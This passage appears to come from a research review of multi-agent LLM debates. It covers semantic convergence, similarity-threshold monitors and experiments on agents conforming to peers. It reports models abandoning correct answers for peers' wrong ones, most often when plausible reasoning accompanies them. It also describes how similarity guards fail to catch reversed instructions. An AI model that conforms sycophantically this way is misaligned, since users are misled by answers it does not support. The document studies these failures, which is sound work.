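The cosine distance between each ten-round block and the first block starts at zero by definition, so a conversation can only move away from its start. The distance grew at first and then leveled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. Therefore, "semantic collapse" doesn't mean that three agents with different views came to share one.

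A plateau doesn't prove that the talk narrowed, because a conversation could keep roaming at a constant distance from its start. Two other measures address this:

- **The Vendi score** estimates how many effectively different meanings a sample of text contains, divided here by the sample's size. It fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third, a decline of only about 3%.
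- **A topic model**, which groups words that tend to occur together and uses no embeddings, found a larger change. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether their distances correspond to differences in meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks on a five-point scale, without seeing the distances or knowing which model had written the text. Both tended to rate more distant pairs as less similar, with rank correlations of −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. This supports using the distances to rank pairs by similarity in meaning, although both raters were language models.

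To compare agents with people, the researchers took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had groups of agents discuss them at the same length. The average distance from the opening text was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for agents. Most of the gap remained after adjusting for the number of contributors. But people on AskReddit often answer the original question without reading the other replies, and they bring in their own experiences, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of conversation on agents.

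The most relevant control for funneling is a single model responding to its own output, which reached a plateau without any peers. Its distance from the start was somewhat greater than that of three agents for DeepSeek-V3, about the same for GPT-4-mini, and smaller for Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. These included more random word choice, prompts that demanded new topics, detailed personas, mixed models, larger groups and unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds. The researchers also trained one model to seek variety and altered another's internal activations to make it less agreeable. None of the interventions reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 made Phi-4's vocabulary about 36 times larger, but the text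 became partly incoherent and its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

These failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most conditions had only three runs per model. Moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, a different program for coordinating agents, raised its average distance by an estimated 0.20, which would more than double the usual level, but with so few runs even that increase was not statistically significant. The experiments rule out a large, dependable gain from most of these methods across the models tested, but they could have missed a useful gain in one model.

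### Do separate conversations end up in the same place?

In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the distances between blocks at the same point in different runs of one model also stayed limited, so restarting the conversation did not reliably take the agents somewhere new. When the researchers sorted the blocks into clusters, though, different runs often occupied different clusters, and a conversation typically stayed in one cluster for long stretches. These clusters lay close together. Different models also remained easy to tell apart.

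The training for variety was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance between runs. But the trained model had begun to repeat nonsense, which differed from run to run, so the runs were far apart without containing more ideas. This measure therefore needs to be read with the transcripts. By contrast, the research proposals in Chen and colleagues' study varied within each session but too little between sessions.

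Separate runs also matter for the statistics, because agents in one conversation respond to the same history. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat each interacting group as a single observation, however many agents it contains. By that rule, the roughly 125,000 messages in the labeling study amount to at most 7,500 independent observations, and fewer if discussions of the same comment tend to go the same way. Kong and colleagues' main experiment has 15 such observations, three for each model.

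## Can a similarity threshold detect funneling?

A similarity threshold can detect that agents' texts have become alike, which is part of what funneling means. It can't show that conversation caused this, because agents that have never communicated often score just as high. It also can't show that the agents agree, because embeddings reflect wording and topic as well as meaning. How much these limits matter depends on which text a monitoring program embeds and what it compares the score with.

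### How a detector works

A typical detector runs after every round of a discussion:

1. **Choose the text.** The program takes one text from each agent, which may be its final answer, a short conclusion or its whole argument.
2. **Embed it.** The program computes an embedding of each text.
3. **Average the similarities.** The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of agents and takes the mean. Three agents make 3 pairs, and five make 10.
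4. **Compare the average with a threshold.** Some programs require a high score for two or more rounds, so that one odd round doesn't count.
5. **Act.** The program stops the debate, lets it continue or asks an agent to argue against the emerging answer.

The same high similarity score is a reason to stop if a program is meant to save money, but a reason to keep going if it is meant to catch premature convergence.

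The similarity score depends on which text the program compares. An answer such as "C" has too little content to embed, so a program should compare such answers directly. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) examines the simplest rule of this kind, which ends a debate as soon as every agent picks the same option. On engineering questions, the rule stopped debates after 1.8 rounds on average, and 17.4% of the answers it stopped on were wrong. In *Mol-Debate* (2026), a system for designing molecules, each debater selects a set of candidates, and the program averages the overlap between pairs of sets. If one debater picks molecules A, B and C and another picks B, C and D, they have two of the four molecules in common, so the overlap is 0.5.

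Comparing longer texts requires embeddings. Whole arguments tend to restate the question and repeat its technical terms, which raises their similarity scores. Conclusions avoid much of this repetition but leave out the reasons, and agents can reach the same answer by different reasoning. The method in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) therefore has each agent summarize its reasoning in a conclusion, then scores the similarity of the conclusions and of the reasoning separately.

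### Three formulas and what they miss

Let e₁ to eₙ be the embeddings of n agents' texts, each scaled to length 1. The mean pairwise similarity is

S = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Because S is an average, it can be the same for a group with a possible lone dissenter and a group without one. With five agents, S is 0.8 if every pair scores 0.8, but also if four agents write identical texts and the fifth scores 0.5 with each of them.

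Another measure is the distance from the group's mean. If m is the average of the n embeddings, then

D = 1 − (1/n) × Σ cos(eᵢ, m)

Chen and colleagues report D alongside the mean pairwise distance, on the grounds that it captures a global alignment that comparisons between pairs can miss. But if all embeddings have length 1, D follows directly from S:

D = 1 − √[(1 + (n − 1)S) / n]

Both five-agent groups therefore have the same D, about 0.08. The individual distances are more useful than their average. In the group with a possible dissenter, the fifth agent lies 0.35 from the mean and each of the others only 0.02.

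The Vendi score adapts an idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. As *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it, the program puts all the similarities in an n-by-n table K, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and show how much of the texts' content lies along each of n independent directions. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

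V is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if they are all at right angles. In the group where every pair scores 0.8, one eigenvalue is 0.84 and the other four are 0.04, so V is 1.94. In the group with the possible dissenter, the eigenvalues are 0.86, 0.14 and three zeros, so V is 1.50. The Vendi score therefore distinguishes two groups that S and D cannot, but it doesn't identify the dissenter or show whether any of the texts contradict one another.

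Measures with similar names can also give different numbers. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) embedded the reasoning of three agents and found a mean similarity of 0.888. If all three pairs had exactly that similarity, the Vendi score would be about 1.4. Patel reported an "effective rank" of 2.17 out of 3 and interpreted it as the diversity of roughly two independent agents. Effective rank uses the same formula as the Vendi score but applies it to the square roots of the eigenvalues, rescaled to add up to 1, which gives small differences more weight. The same texts can score 1.4 or 2.2 depending on the measure, so neither number is a literal count of independent opinions.

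The most common of these measures is mean pairwise distance, which is 1 − S. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) compared 21 measures on datasets with controlled diversity, varying the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread among them, and how different the topics were from one another. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three, and graph entropy did best overall. Each dataset had 10,000 items, though, so the ranking may not hold for a debate among three or five agents.

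### Stopping when the drafts settle

Some systems compare a text with its own earlier version instead of comparing agents with one another. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies two agents, a writer that answers a question from supplied passages and a critic that comments on the answer so the writer can revise it. After each revision, the program computes the cosine distance between the new draft and the previous one. The loop ends once the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds.

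One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distances after the first three revisions were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended with the fourth draft.

On 60 test questions with the small Llama 3.1 8B, the rule stopped the loop after 3.9 rounds on average. This used 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than always running six rounds. Another copy of the same model scored the answers for quality, and the average score hardly changed.

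Simpler rules did at least as well. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens, again with no detectable loss of quality. Returning the first draft saved 86% and had the highest average score of any practical rule, 0.700. The average after six rounds was 0.670, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer measuring semantic change to counting rounds.

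A settled draft wasn't necessarily the best one. If the program could have picked the highest-scoring draft for each question, the average would have been 0.785. Some of that gain is an artifact, because the highest of six noisy ratings is usually above their average even if all six drafts are equally good. Shrivastava also notes that the questions have short answers, which leave little room for improvement, so long reports might benefit more from revision.

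Small distances have at least two explanations. The writer may have answered the question fully (completion), or the critic may have stopped finding faults that are still there (premature closure). A similarity threshold cannot distinguish the two. The same ambiguity arises when agents' messages stop changing during a debate.

### A worked example with a baseline

In an invented example, three agents in the roles of a doctor, an accountant and a patients' representative discuss whether a hospital should buy a new scanner. In the first round, each writes a short opening from its own point of view, and the openings have a mean similarity of 0.66. By the last round, each has written a full recommendation, and the mean is 0.90. A program with a fixed threshold of 0.85 raises an alert.

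The developer then builds an independent baseline. Agents with the same model and roles write and revise full recommendations on the same question, but none of them sees another's work. The mean similarity of these groups averages 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold two standard deviations above the baseline is 0.84 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.92. The debate scored 0.90, so this threshold doesn't flag it.

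The baseline suggests that 0.18 of the 0.24 rise would have happened anyway, because the agents went from short openings to full recommendations on one topic. The other 0.06 is 1.5 standard deviations. If the baseline scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of independent groups would score 0.90 or more, so the debate is weak evidence that the agents influenced one another. The rule didn't flag the debate, but that doesn't show that they had no influence.

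The 0.92 threshold is imprecise. If the developer ran only ten baseline groups, the true standard deviation could easily be 0.03 or 0.05, which would put the threshold anywhere from 0.90 to 0.94. Repeated checks also cause more false alarms. About 2.3% of independent groups would cross the threshold on a single check, but around 11% would cross it at least once in five checks if the rounds were unrelated.

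The two rules also differ in what they test. The baseline rule tests whether the agents became more alike than they would have been without talking, while the fixed threshold tests only how alike they are. If all three agents share a mistaken belief from training, they will agree in the baseline too, so the baseline rule will not detect their silent agreement. The fixed threshold would detect it, but it would also flag agents that agreed for good reasons.

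Real baselines can be higher than the invented one. Patel's three agents all ran on Qwen2.5-14B but had different roles, including a "skeptical verifier". They solved 100 school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the reasoning they wrote before reading each other's work had an average similarity of 0.888. A threshold of 0.85 would typically have fired before the discussion began. Reza's average after a debate was no higher, at 0.88, although Reza used a different model and task.

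### Setting a threshold from labeled cases

Calibration means choosing a threshold using labeled debates, for example ones marked premature or sound. Any threshold has a false-alarm rate, the share of sound debates it flags, and a miss rate, the share of premature debates it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 debates are premature and that both error rates are 20%. The program flags 16 of the 20 premature debates, but also 16 of the 80 sound ones, so half of its alerts are false. That may be acceptable if an alert only leads to one more round of discussion, but not if a doctor has to review every flagged case. Whatever balance the developer chooses between the two rates, they need to check both on debates that were not used to set the threshold.

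Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, built a calibrated stopping rule, although its scores come from a language model and not from cosine similarity. After each round the model rates the agents' agreement, s, from 0 to 1. The program has two probability curves from labeled debates, f₁ for scores in debates that converged usefully and f₀ for scores in the others. It keeps a running total of the evidence:

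Λ = Σ ln[f₁(s) / f₀(s)], summed over the rounds so far

The debate stops when Λ reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], where α is the acceptable rate of stopping when the agents haven't converged usefully and β is the acceptable rate of missing useful convergence. With both at 5%, the limit is ln 19, or about 2.94. If Λ falls to −2.94, the program reports no consensus. With the curves from one of Morandi's simulations, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once. A score of 0.65 adds about 1.50, so the debate ends after two such rounds.

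The guarantee behind these limits assumes that the rounds are independent, but they aren't, because agents remember what they read. Morandi simulated correlated rounds, and the error rates rose only to about 7% even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.6.

Morandi then tested the rule on debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, calibrating it on 40 debates per dataset, each labeled by whether its final answer was right. On GSM8K, agreement averaged 0.85 in debates that ended correctly and 0.38 in those that didn't. The rule stopped almost every debate after one round. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, agreement averaged 0.93 in correct debates and 0.95 in incorrect ones. No threshold could separate scores like these, and 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds.

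There is very little evidence about incorrect debates. These models answered about 94% of the MMLU questions and up to 99% of the GSM8K questions correctly in the main test. If their accuracy was similar during calibration, 40 debates would include only two or three wrong answers on MMLU and perhaps one on GSM8K. The low GSM8K average of 0.38 could come from a single debate.

Answer correctness is also only a proxy for whether agents converged prematurely, which is the label a detector needs. Pitre and colleagues had a model label debates without showing it the outcomes, and it found premature consensus almost equally often in debates that ended in correct and incorrect answers. A threshold that predicts wrong answers might therefore be poor at detecting premature consensus.

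### Why one number doesn't suit every debate

Changing the embedding model can move scores across a threshold even if the texts stay the same. Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of research proposals from groups organized in five ways, using an OpenAI embedding model and an open model called BGE-large. Mean similarity ranged from 0.689 to 0.775 with the OpenAI model and from 0.734 to 0.813 with BGE-large. A threshold of 0.75 would flag one of the five arrangements with the OpenAI model and three with BGE-large. Both models ranked the arrangements in the same order by mean similarity, so changing the model affected comparisons between them less than it would have affected the results of a fixed threshold.

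Patel saw a smaller shift, from 0.888 to 0.908, after switching embedding models. The 0.908 figure comes from only 50 questions, so the questions may account for part of the shift.

Topic also affects similarity scores. Patel's agents had a similarity score of 0.904 on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and Patel suggests that agents converge more tightly when they know fewer ways to solve a problem. But solutions to harder problems may also share more notation. Patel acknowledges that the embedding similarity scores partly reflect similar topics rather than similar reasoning.

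A change in length can look like a change in meaning. In Shrivastava's cypress example, the first revision lengthened the draft from 16 words to 82 and also produced the largest distance. Later revisions lengthened it by smaller proportions and produced smaller distances. To limit this problem, Kong and colleagues computed their Vendi scores on blocks of text with equal numbers of tokens. Comparisons also need equal numbers of texts, because a Vendi score can't exceed the number of texts it is computed on.

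Format has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues required every proposal to have a title, a motivation, a hypothesis and a sketch of the method, so that differences in layout wouldn't count as differences in ideas. A shared template probably raises all the similarity scores. A threshold calibrated on such proposals would then be too high for free conversation and would miss real narrowing.

Patel recommends testing an embedding model before relying on it, by checking on a separate sample that texts with different answers lie further apart. This is a sensible minimum, but the test would need to be repeated whenever the topic, format or model changed.

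### Opposite meanings can score as nearly identical

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited similarity cut-offs in software for building agents. Developers use these cut-offs to decide, for example, whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing or whether a stored answer can be reused for a new question. One was a "drift guard" in a working system, which would raise an alert if the similarity between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60.

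Frias tested the guard on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 faithful rewrites, and it passed all of them. Every meaning-breaking edit had a similarity of at least 0.83, which was too high to trigger the guard. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer" it for participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608. Some of the hardest edits to detect were small but serious, such as changing "must" to "should" or altering a quantity.

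Part of the cause is that reversing an instruction often takes only a word or two, while a faithful restatement may replace nearly every word. In Frias's test set, a typical reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. Overlap is the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. A score that depends heavily on wording will therefore tend to rank the reversal as closer to the original.

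To separate wording from meaning, Frias built 80 pairs of texts with either the same or opposite meanings, and included pairs with high and low word overlap in both groups. Frias then tested nine configurations of seven embedding models at five similarity cut-offs found in real software or vendors' advice, from 0.30 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on same-meaning and opposite-meaning pairs, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score at any of these cut-offs was 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

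The embeddings did contain some information that distinguishes reversals from paraphrases. When the two had the same high word overlap, the two strongest embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons. A fixed cut-off lost much of this information because the best cut-off typically differed by 0.26 between pairs with high word overlap and pairs with low overlap. Monitoring programs don't normally adjust the cut-off for overlap.

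In a debate, a similarity threshold could make the corresponding error of mistaking conflict for convergence. "The scan shows a clot" and "The scan shows no clot" differ by one word, so a program that stops at high similarity could end the discussion when the agents most need to continue. The program could also miss agreement between agents that use different words.

Frias tested pairs of short texts, not debates, so the audit doesn't show how often either error would occur in a debate. Debaters usually write paragraphs, and opposing conclusions tend to come with different reasons, which would lower their similarity. The samples were also small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap in each of two tasks. A single annotator supplied the labels, and one model generated the texts. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end.

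### Entailment as an alternative

Entailment is closer than similarity to what a funneling detector needs to measure. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "The clot is in the left lung" implies "The patient has a clot", but not the reverse.

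Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Emergent Alignment*, average the two directions in a method called REMAP:

m(u, v) = ½ [p(u implies v) + p(v implies u)]

If the probabilities for the two clot sentences were 0.98 and 0.10, m would be 0.54. A good paraphrase should score near 1. Reversals and unrelated sentences should both score near 0, so a program that looks for disagreement would need the model's separate estimate of contradiction to tell them apart.

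REMAP doesn't compare agents with one another. It compares each agent's reasoning with a reference list of the facts needed to answer the question. For each fact the program finds the agent's best-matching statement, then averages these matches over all the facts and agents to get a coverage score, C. "Alignment" in the paper's title refers to this match with the reference reasoning. To find what interaction added, the researchers also had the agents revise alone for the same number of rounds:

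E = (change in C with peers) − (change in C alone)

Suppose coverage rises from 0.30 to 0.45 in a discussion and from 0.30 to 0.34 when the agents work alone. E is then 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. The agents working alone provide an independent baseline, which Reza's debates lacked.

Wang, Li and colleagues gave three agents different pieces of the evidence for each question. E was positive for all seven models on the MuSiQue dataset and for six of them on 2Wiki. A positive E can also mean that the agents lost less than they would have alone, as happened with DeepSeek V3.2 on MuSiQue. In these tests, becoming more alike was often an improvement because the agents were picking up facts they lacked, but a similarity threshold would treat this the same as copying a mistake.

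The researchers also replaced the entailment score with cosine similarity from MiniLM, a small embedding model. They checked how closely each version tracked the agents' recovery of known facts from their peers, which a separate word-matching program counted. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Agents' model and dataset | Entailment | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, MuSiQue | 0.525 | 0.485 |
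| Qwen, MuSiQue | 0.664 | 0.562 |
| Gemini, 2Wiki | 0.612 | −0.223 |
| Qwen, 2Wiki | 0.606 | 0.569 |

Entailment did better in all four cases, but by a large margin only for Gemini on 2Wiki, where cosine similarity pointed in the wrong direction. MiniLM is also a weak baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how the strongest embedding models would have done.

REMAP needs a reference answer, so it suits research but not live monitoring of a debate whose answer is still unknown. It also measures what agents gained from talking, not whether they stopped too early. A live program could instead check whether the agents' conclusions imply one another, but Frias's results suggest this check may be unreliable. An entailment model separated faithful rewrites from broken ones fairly well on one set of texts, scoring 0.831 where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.533 on a second set written separately.

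### Has anyone validated a threshold for premature convergence?

Nobody appears to have published a similarity threshold validated against labeled cases of premature convergence. The existing thresholds were set for other purposes. Shrivastava chose 0.06 to save tokens, and the cut-offs that Frias audited are used to judge whether two texts are interchangeable.

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) checked a similarity threshold against labels, but for merging matching steps from separate solutions. At a cut-off of 0.55, its program discarded 83.1% of the pairs of steps as too different. A language model judged that only 1.7% of the discarded pairs made the same claim. That share stayed between 1.5% and 2.3% at the other cut-offs, from 0.45 to 0.75, so the exact value made little difference. The check covers only missed matches, because the same model later reviews the pairs that the program keeps.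 A debate monitor without this second stage would also need a low rate of false matches.

Human judgments give the scores some support. Chen and colleagues asked five doctoral students in AI which of two sets of proposals contained more diverse ideas. The majority's choice matched the Vendi score in 87% of comparisons, the distance from the mean in 82% and the mean pairwise distance in 81%. This is good evidence for using such scores to rank sets of proposals, but it doesn't show at what level a set becomes too uniform. The students also judged finished proposals from many sessions, not the course of a single debate.

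To validate a similarity threshold directly, researchers would first need readers to judge, without knowing the outcome, whether the agents in a set of debates examined the evidence and the alternatives before settling on an answer. They would also need independent baselines for the same questions, and they would have to fix the threshold in advance and then test it on new topics and models. The judgments would probably take the most work, because the readers would have to know each question well enough to notice what the agents had left unexamined.

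## Does reading one another's outputs cause agents to converge?

Reading one another's outputs often makes agents agree more than they would if they revised their answers alone. The effect varies with the model, and agents running one small model agreed less after reading their peers' outputs. Researchers can't measure the size of the effect from a debate alone, because agents also change many answers, and can move closer together, without reading anyone else's.

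### The comparison that a causal claim needs

If ten agents agree more after a debate than before it, three things have changed in between. The agents have read their peers' answers, had another try at the question, and received a longer input. To separate these, researchers can start several groups from the same first answers and vary what the agents read next:

- **Peers' answers:** each agent sees its own earlier answer and those of its peers, often with their reasoning.
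- **Nothing from peers:** each agent sees only its own earlier answer, with the same request to reconsider.
- **Irrelevant text:** each agent also sees text of about the same length as the peers' answers, but unrelated to the question.

Comparing agents that read their peers' answers with agents that revise alone gives an estimate of the effect of those answers. If irrelevant text does not have the same effect, the extra length does not explain it.

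A study of convergence has to measure agreement between agents, not just count how many answers change, because an agent that changes its answer may be moving away from the group.

### Ten copies of one model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran all three conditions with teams of ten identical agents. They used three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting.

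Each agent answered once and then revised twice. In the peer condition, it read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the irrelevant-text condition, it read reasoning about other problems from the same dataset. The team's answer was the most common one, and "agreement" here is the share of agents that gave it. The table shows the results after the last revision:

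| Dataset and model | Agreement (%): peers, alone, irrelevant text | Team accuracy (%): peers, alone, irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 83.5, 73.0, 71.4 | 58.8, 61.0, 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 67.6, 46.5, 40.1 | 39.3, 41.0, 40.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 42.3, 55.2, 48.7 | 20.7, 48.3, 31.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 90.1, 81.7, 80.5 | 60.7, 66.7, 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 79.6, 64.0, 62.1 | 45.0, 47.7, 43.7 |
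| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 83.5, 84.1, 81.2 | 62.0, 65.3, 65.3 |

With Qwen and Llama, reading peers' outputs raised agreement by 8 to 21 percentage points over revising alone. With Ministral, it made almost no difference on MMLU-Hard and lowered agreement by 13 points on GSM-Hard. Irrelevant text never produced more agreement than revising alone, so longer input does not explain the rise with Qwen and Llama.

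A before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate the effect of peers, as the first-round figures for Qwen show. On GSM-Hard, agreement rose from 58.4% to 83.5% with peers, but it also rose to 73.0% without them, so more than half of the increase would have happened anyway. On MMLU-Hard, agreement rose only from 87.2% to 90.1% with peers but fell to 81.7% without them, so the peers' effect was about 8 points, not 3.

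The irrelevant text was an imperfect control. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the agents' total input was about 30% shorter than in the peer condition. The text also contained sensible reasoning about other math problems, which may have helped with the arithmetic.

Reading peers' answers did not improve accuracy over revising alone in any row of the table. On GSM-Hard, a single Qwen agent answering once solved 25.6% of the problems and the debating team solved 58.8%, but revising alone accounts for all of that gain. Without the revising-alone control, a developer could easily have attributed this gain to the peers' answers.

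The evidence that peers did harm is strongest for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where the gap is almost 28 points. Qwen's GSM-Hard row uses 1,017 problems, but every other row uses only 100 questions, each run three times. Some of the published significance tests are also doubtful. Ministral's MMLU-Hard accuracies with peers and alone differ by ten answers in 300, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.002 for that difference, although the test it describes can't give one below 0.004.

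Limits on answer length can also distort these comparisons. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each MMLU-Hard answer to 350 tokens, Ministral agents that had read their peers' answers wrote so much that the limit cut off 82% of their last answers before the final choice. Debate then appeared 26 points less accurate than revising alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3 points.

### Matching the majority is not the same as following it

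Bertalanič and Fortuna report a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5% and describe it as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer. As defined in the appendix, though, the rate counts every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including agents that gave that answer from the start. The 85.5% comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where agreement was already 87.2% before the agents read one another's outputs. When Qwen agents read about unrelated questions, the rate was 25%, the level expected by chance with four options.

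The rates at which agents changed their answers are more informative. In the last round, Ministral agents that had read their peers on GSM-Hard abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers and corrected 10.7% of their wrong ones. Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers on the same dataset and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones. Qwen agents also abandoned 6.2% of their correct answers when they revised alone and 7.1% when they read irrelevant text, so reading their peers accounted for few of those losses.

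Two smaller tests suggest that the effect on agreement is not limited to the weakest models. On 100 GSM-Hard problems, teams of Qwen2.5-32B reached 96.5% agreement when agents read their peers' outputs and 79.3% when they revised alone. No team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Agents using Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, changed only 2% to 6% of their answers per round. Debate raised that model's accuracy on MMLU-Hard to 90%, compared with 87% for revising alone. The difference is small, but it goes against the pattern in the table.

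### How many changes do peers cause?

In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered disputed questions on their own, 46.9% when they saw their peers' bare answers, and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Seeing the bare answers therefore added about 10 percentage points, and seeing the reasoning added about 4 more.

Of the answer changes that agents made after seeing a peer's bare answer, 55% were in cases where the agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, and only 39% were strict conformity. Agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone switched to a peer's bare answer in 29.3% of cases.

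Even that figure probably includes some chance changes. On another dataset, GPQA-Diamond, three identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22% of pairs, even with random variation set to the minimum. An agent that kept its answer in the one solo revision might have changed it in a second. GPT-4o also changed more of its answers when asked to reconsider (16.7%) than when asked to answer again (8.8%).

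Peers can also prevent changes. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone but only 48% after seeing its peers' answers. It still switched to a peer's answer in about 39% of the cases where it had kept its own answer when reconsidering alone. The corresponding rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 22%.

The clearest causal evidence comes from a test in which Hao and colleagues wrote the peers' answers themselves. They took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and had still answered wrongly after reconsidering alone. The question and GPT-4o's first answer stayed the same, and only the answers attributed to four peers varied:

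| Peers with the correct answer | GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

In the first two rows, three peers gave the same wrong answer, and the fourth gave either a different wrong answer or the correct one. No peer gave reasoning. Only the listed answers differed, so they must have caused the rise in accuracy. The table also shows that GPT-4o responded mainly to how many peers supported an answer. A single correct peer raised accuracy only a little when the other three agreed on a wrong answer.

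### Does the peer's reasoning matter?

In another test, one peer gave a wrong answer and the researchers varied the text that came with it. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer:

| Text from the peer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
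| General remarks that don't address the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the problem | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with plausible reasoning. Compared with a bare claim, general remarks made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. Length may explain some of the difference between plausible reasoning and general remarks, because the reasoning was about 100 tokens longer.

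The rates don't describe ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to sway and presented the correct answer to each model as its own earlier answer. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had actually started with the same wrong answer that the peer gave, so some of its "adoptions" may have been returns to its first choice.

This influence had no net effect on the accuracy of the group's decisions. The majority vote was correct on 77.35% of the full 4,900 questions, both when agents revised alone and when they read their peers' answers and reasoning. Compared with revising alone, reading peers' answers and reasoning changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong.

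### Complete solutions and the "interaction tax"

Multiple-choice answers leave little room for variety. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, studied 11 problems with many possible solutions, such as packing circles into a square, finding a short route through 100 cities or designing a drug-like molecule. A program scored every solution, usually on a scale from 0 for a trivial solution to 1 for the best known result.

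The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude did best at circle packing, GPT-4o at a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Gemini at "difference bases", which are small sets of numbers whose differences cover a required range. A mixed team therefore starts with more varied solutions than three copies of one model. The "interaction tax" is the loss that results if agents give up that variety after reading one another's complete solutions.

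To measure it, the researchers took a team's score under a given procedure and subtracted the score of the same agents working in parallel without contact. A positive result means that interaction helped. In the table, the averages over eight tasks are the paper's, and the averages without the Erdős problem follow from its rounded per-task results:

| Procedure | Same model, all tasks | Mixed models, all tasks | Same model, without Erdős | Mixed models, without Erdős |
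|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent revises the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 | −0.003 | −0.014 |
| MAgICoRe: a solver, a reviewer and a refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Debate: two agents exchange critiques, and a third merges their solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.007 | −0.109 |
| Mixture-of-agents: three agents work separately, and a fourth merges their solutions | +0.012 | +0.016 | +0.003 | +0.009 |

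Over all eight tasks, interaction helped same-model teams and hurt mixed ones in the first three procedures. Mixture-of-agents, in which the proposers never read one another's work, avoided this harm. In a fifth procedure, a planner divided the task among several agents, and both kinds of team did worse. None of the multi-agent procedures beat the best single-agent method on average.

Much of the pattern depends on the Erdős problem. Without it, the gains of same-model teams disappear, the loss of mixed teams in MAgICoRe disappears, and their loss in Chain becomes smaller. Mixed teams still show a clear loss only in Debate.

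On the Erdős problem, GPT-4o always returned a constant function, which happened to score 0.710, while Claude and Gemini averaged below 0.15. A mixed team that works in parallel and keeps its best solution gets GPT-4o's high score without any interaction, so interaction can add little and could lower the score substantially. A same-model team of Claude or Gemini agents starts low and has room to improve. A strong parallel baseline makes a loss easier to record, though Ann and colleagues cite its strength as their reason for calling the mixed teams' losses a conservative finding.

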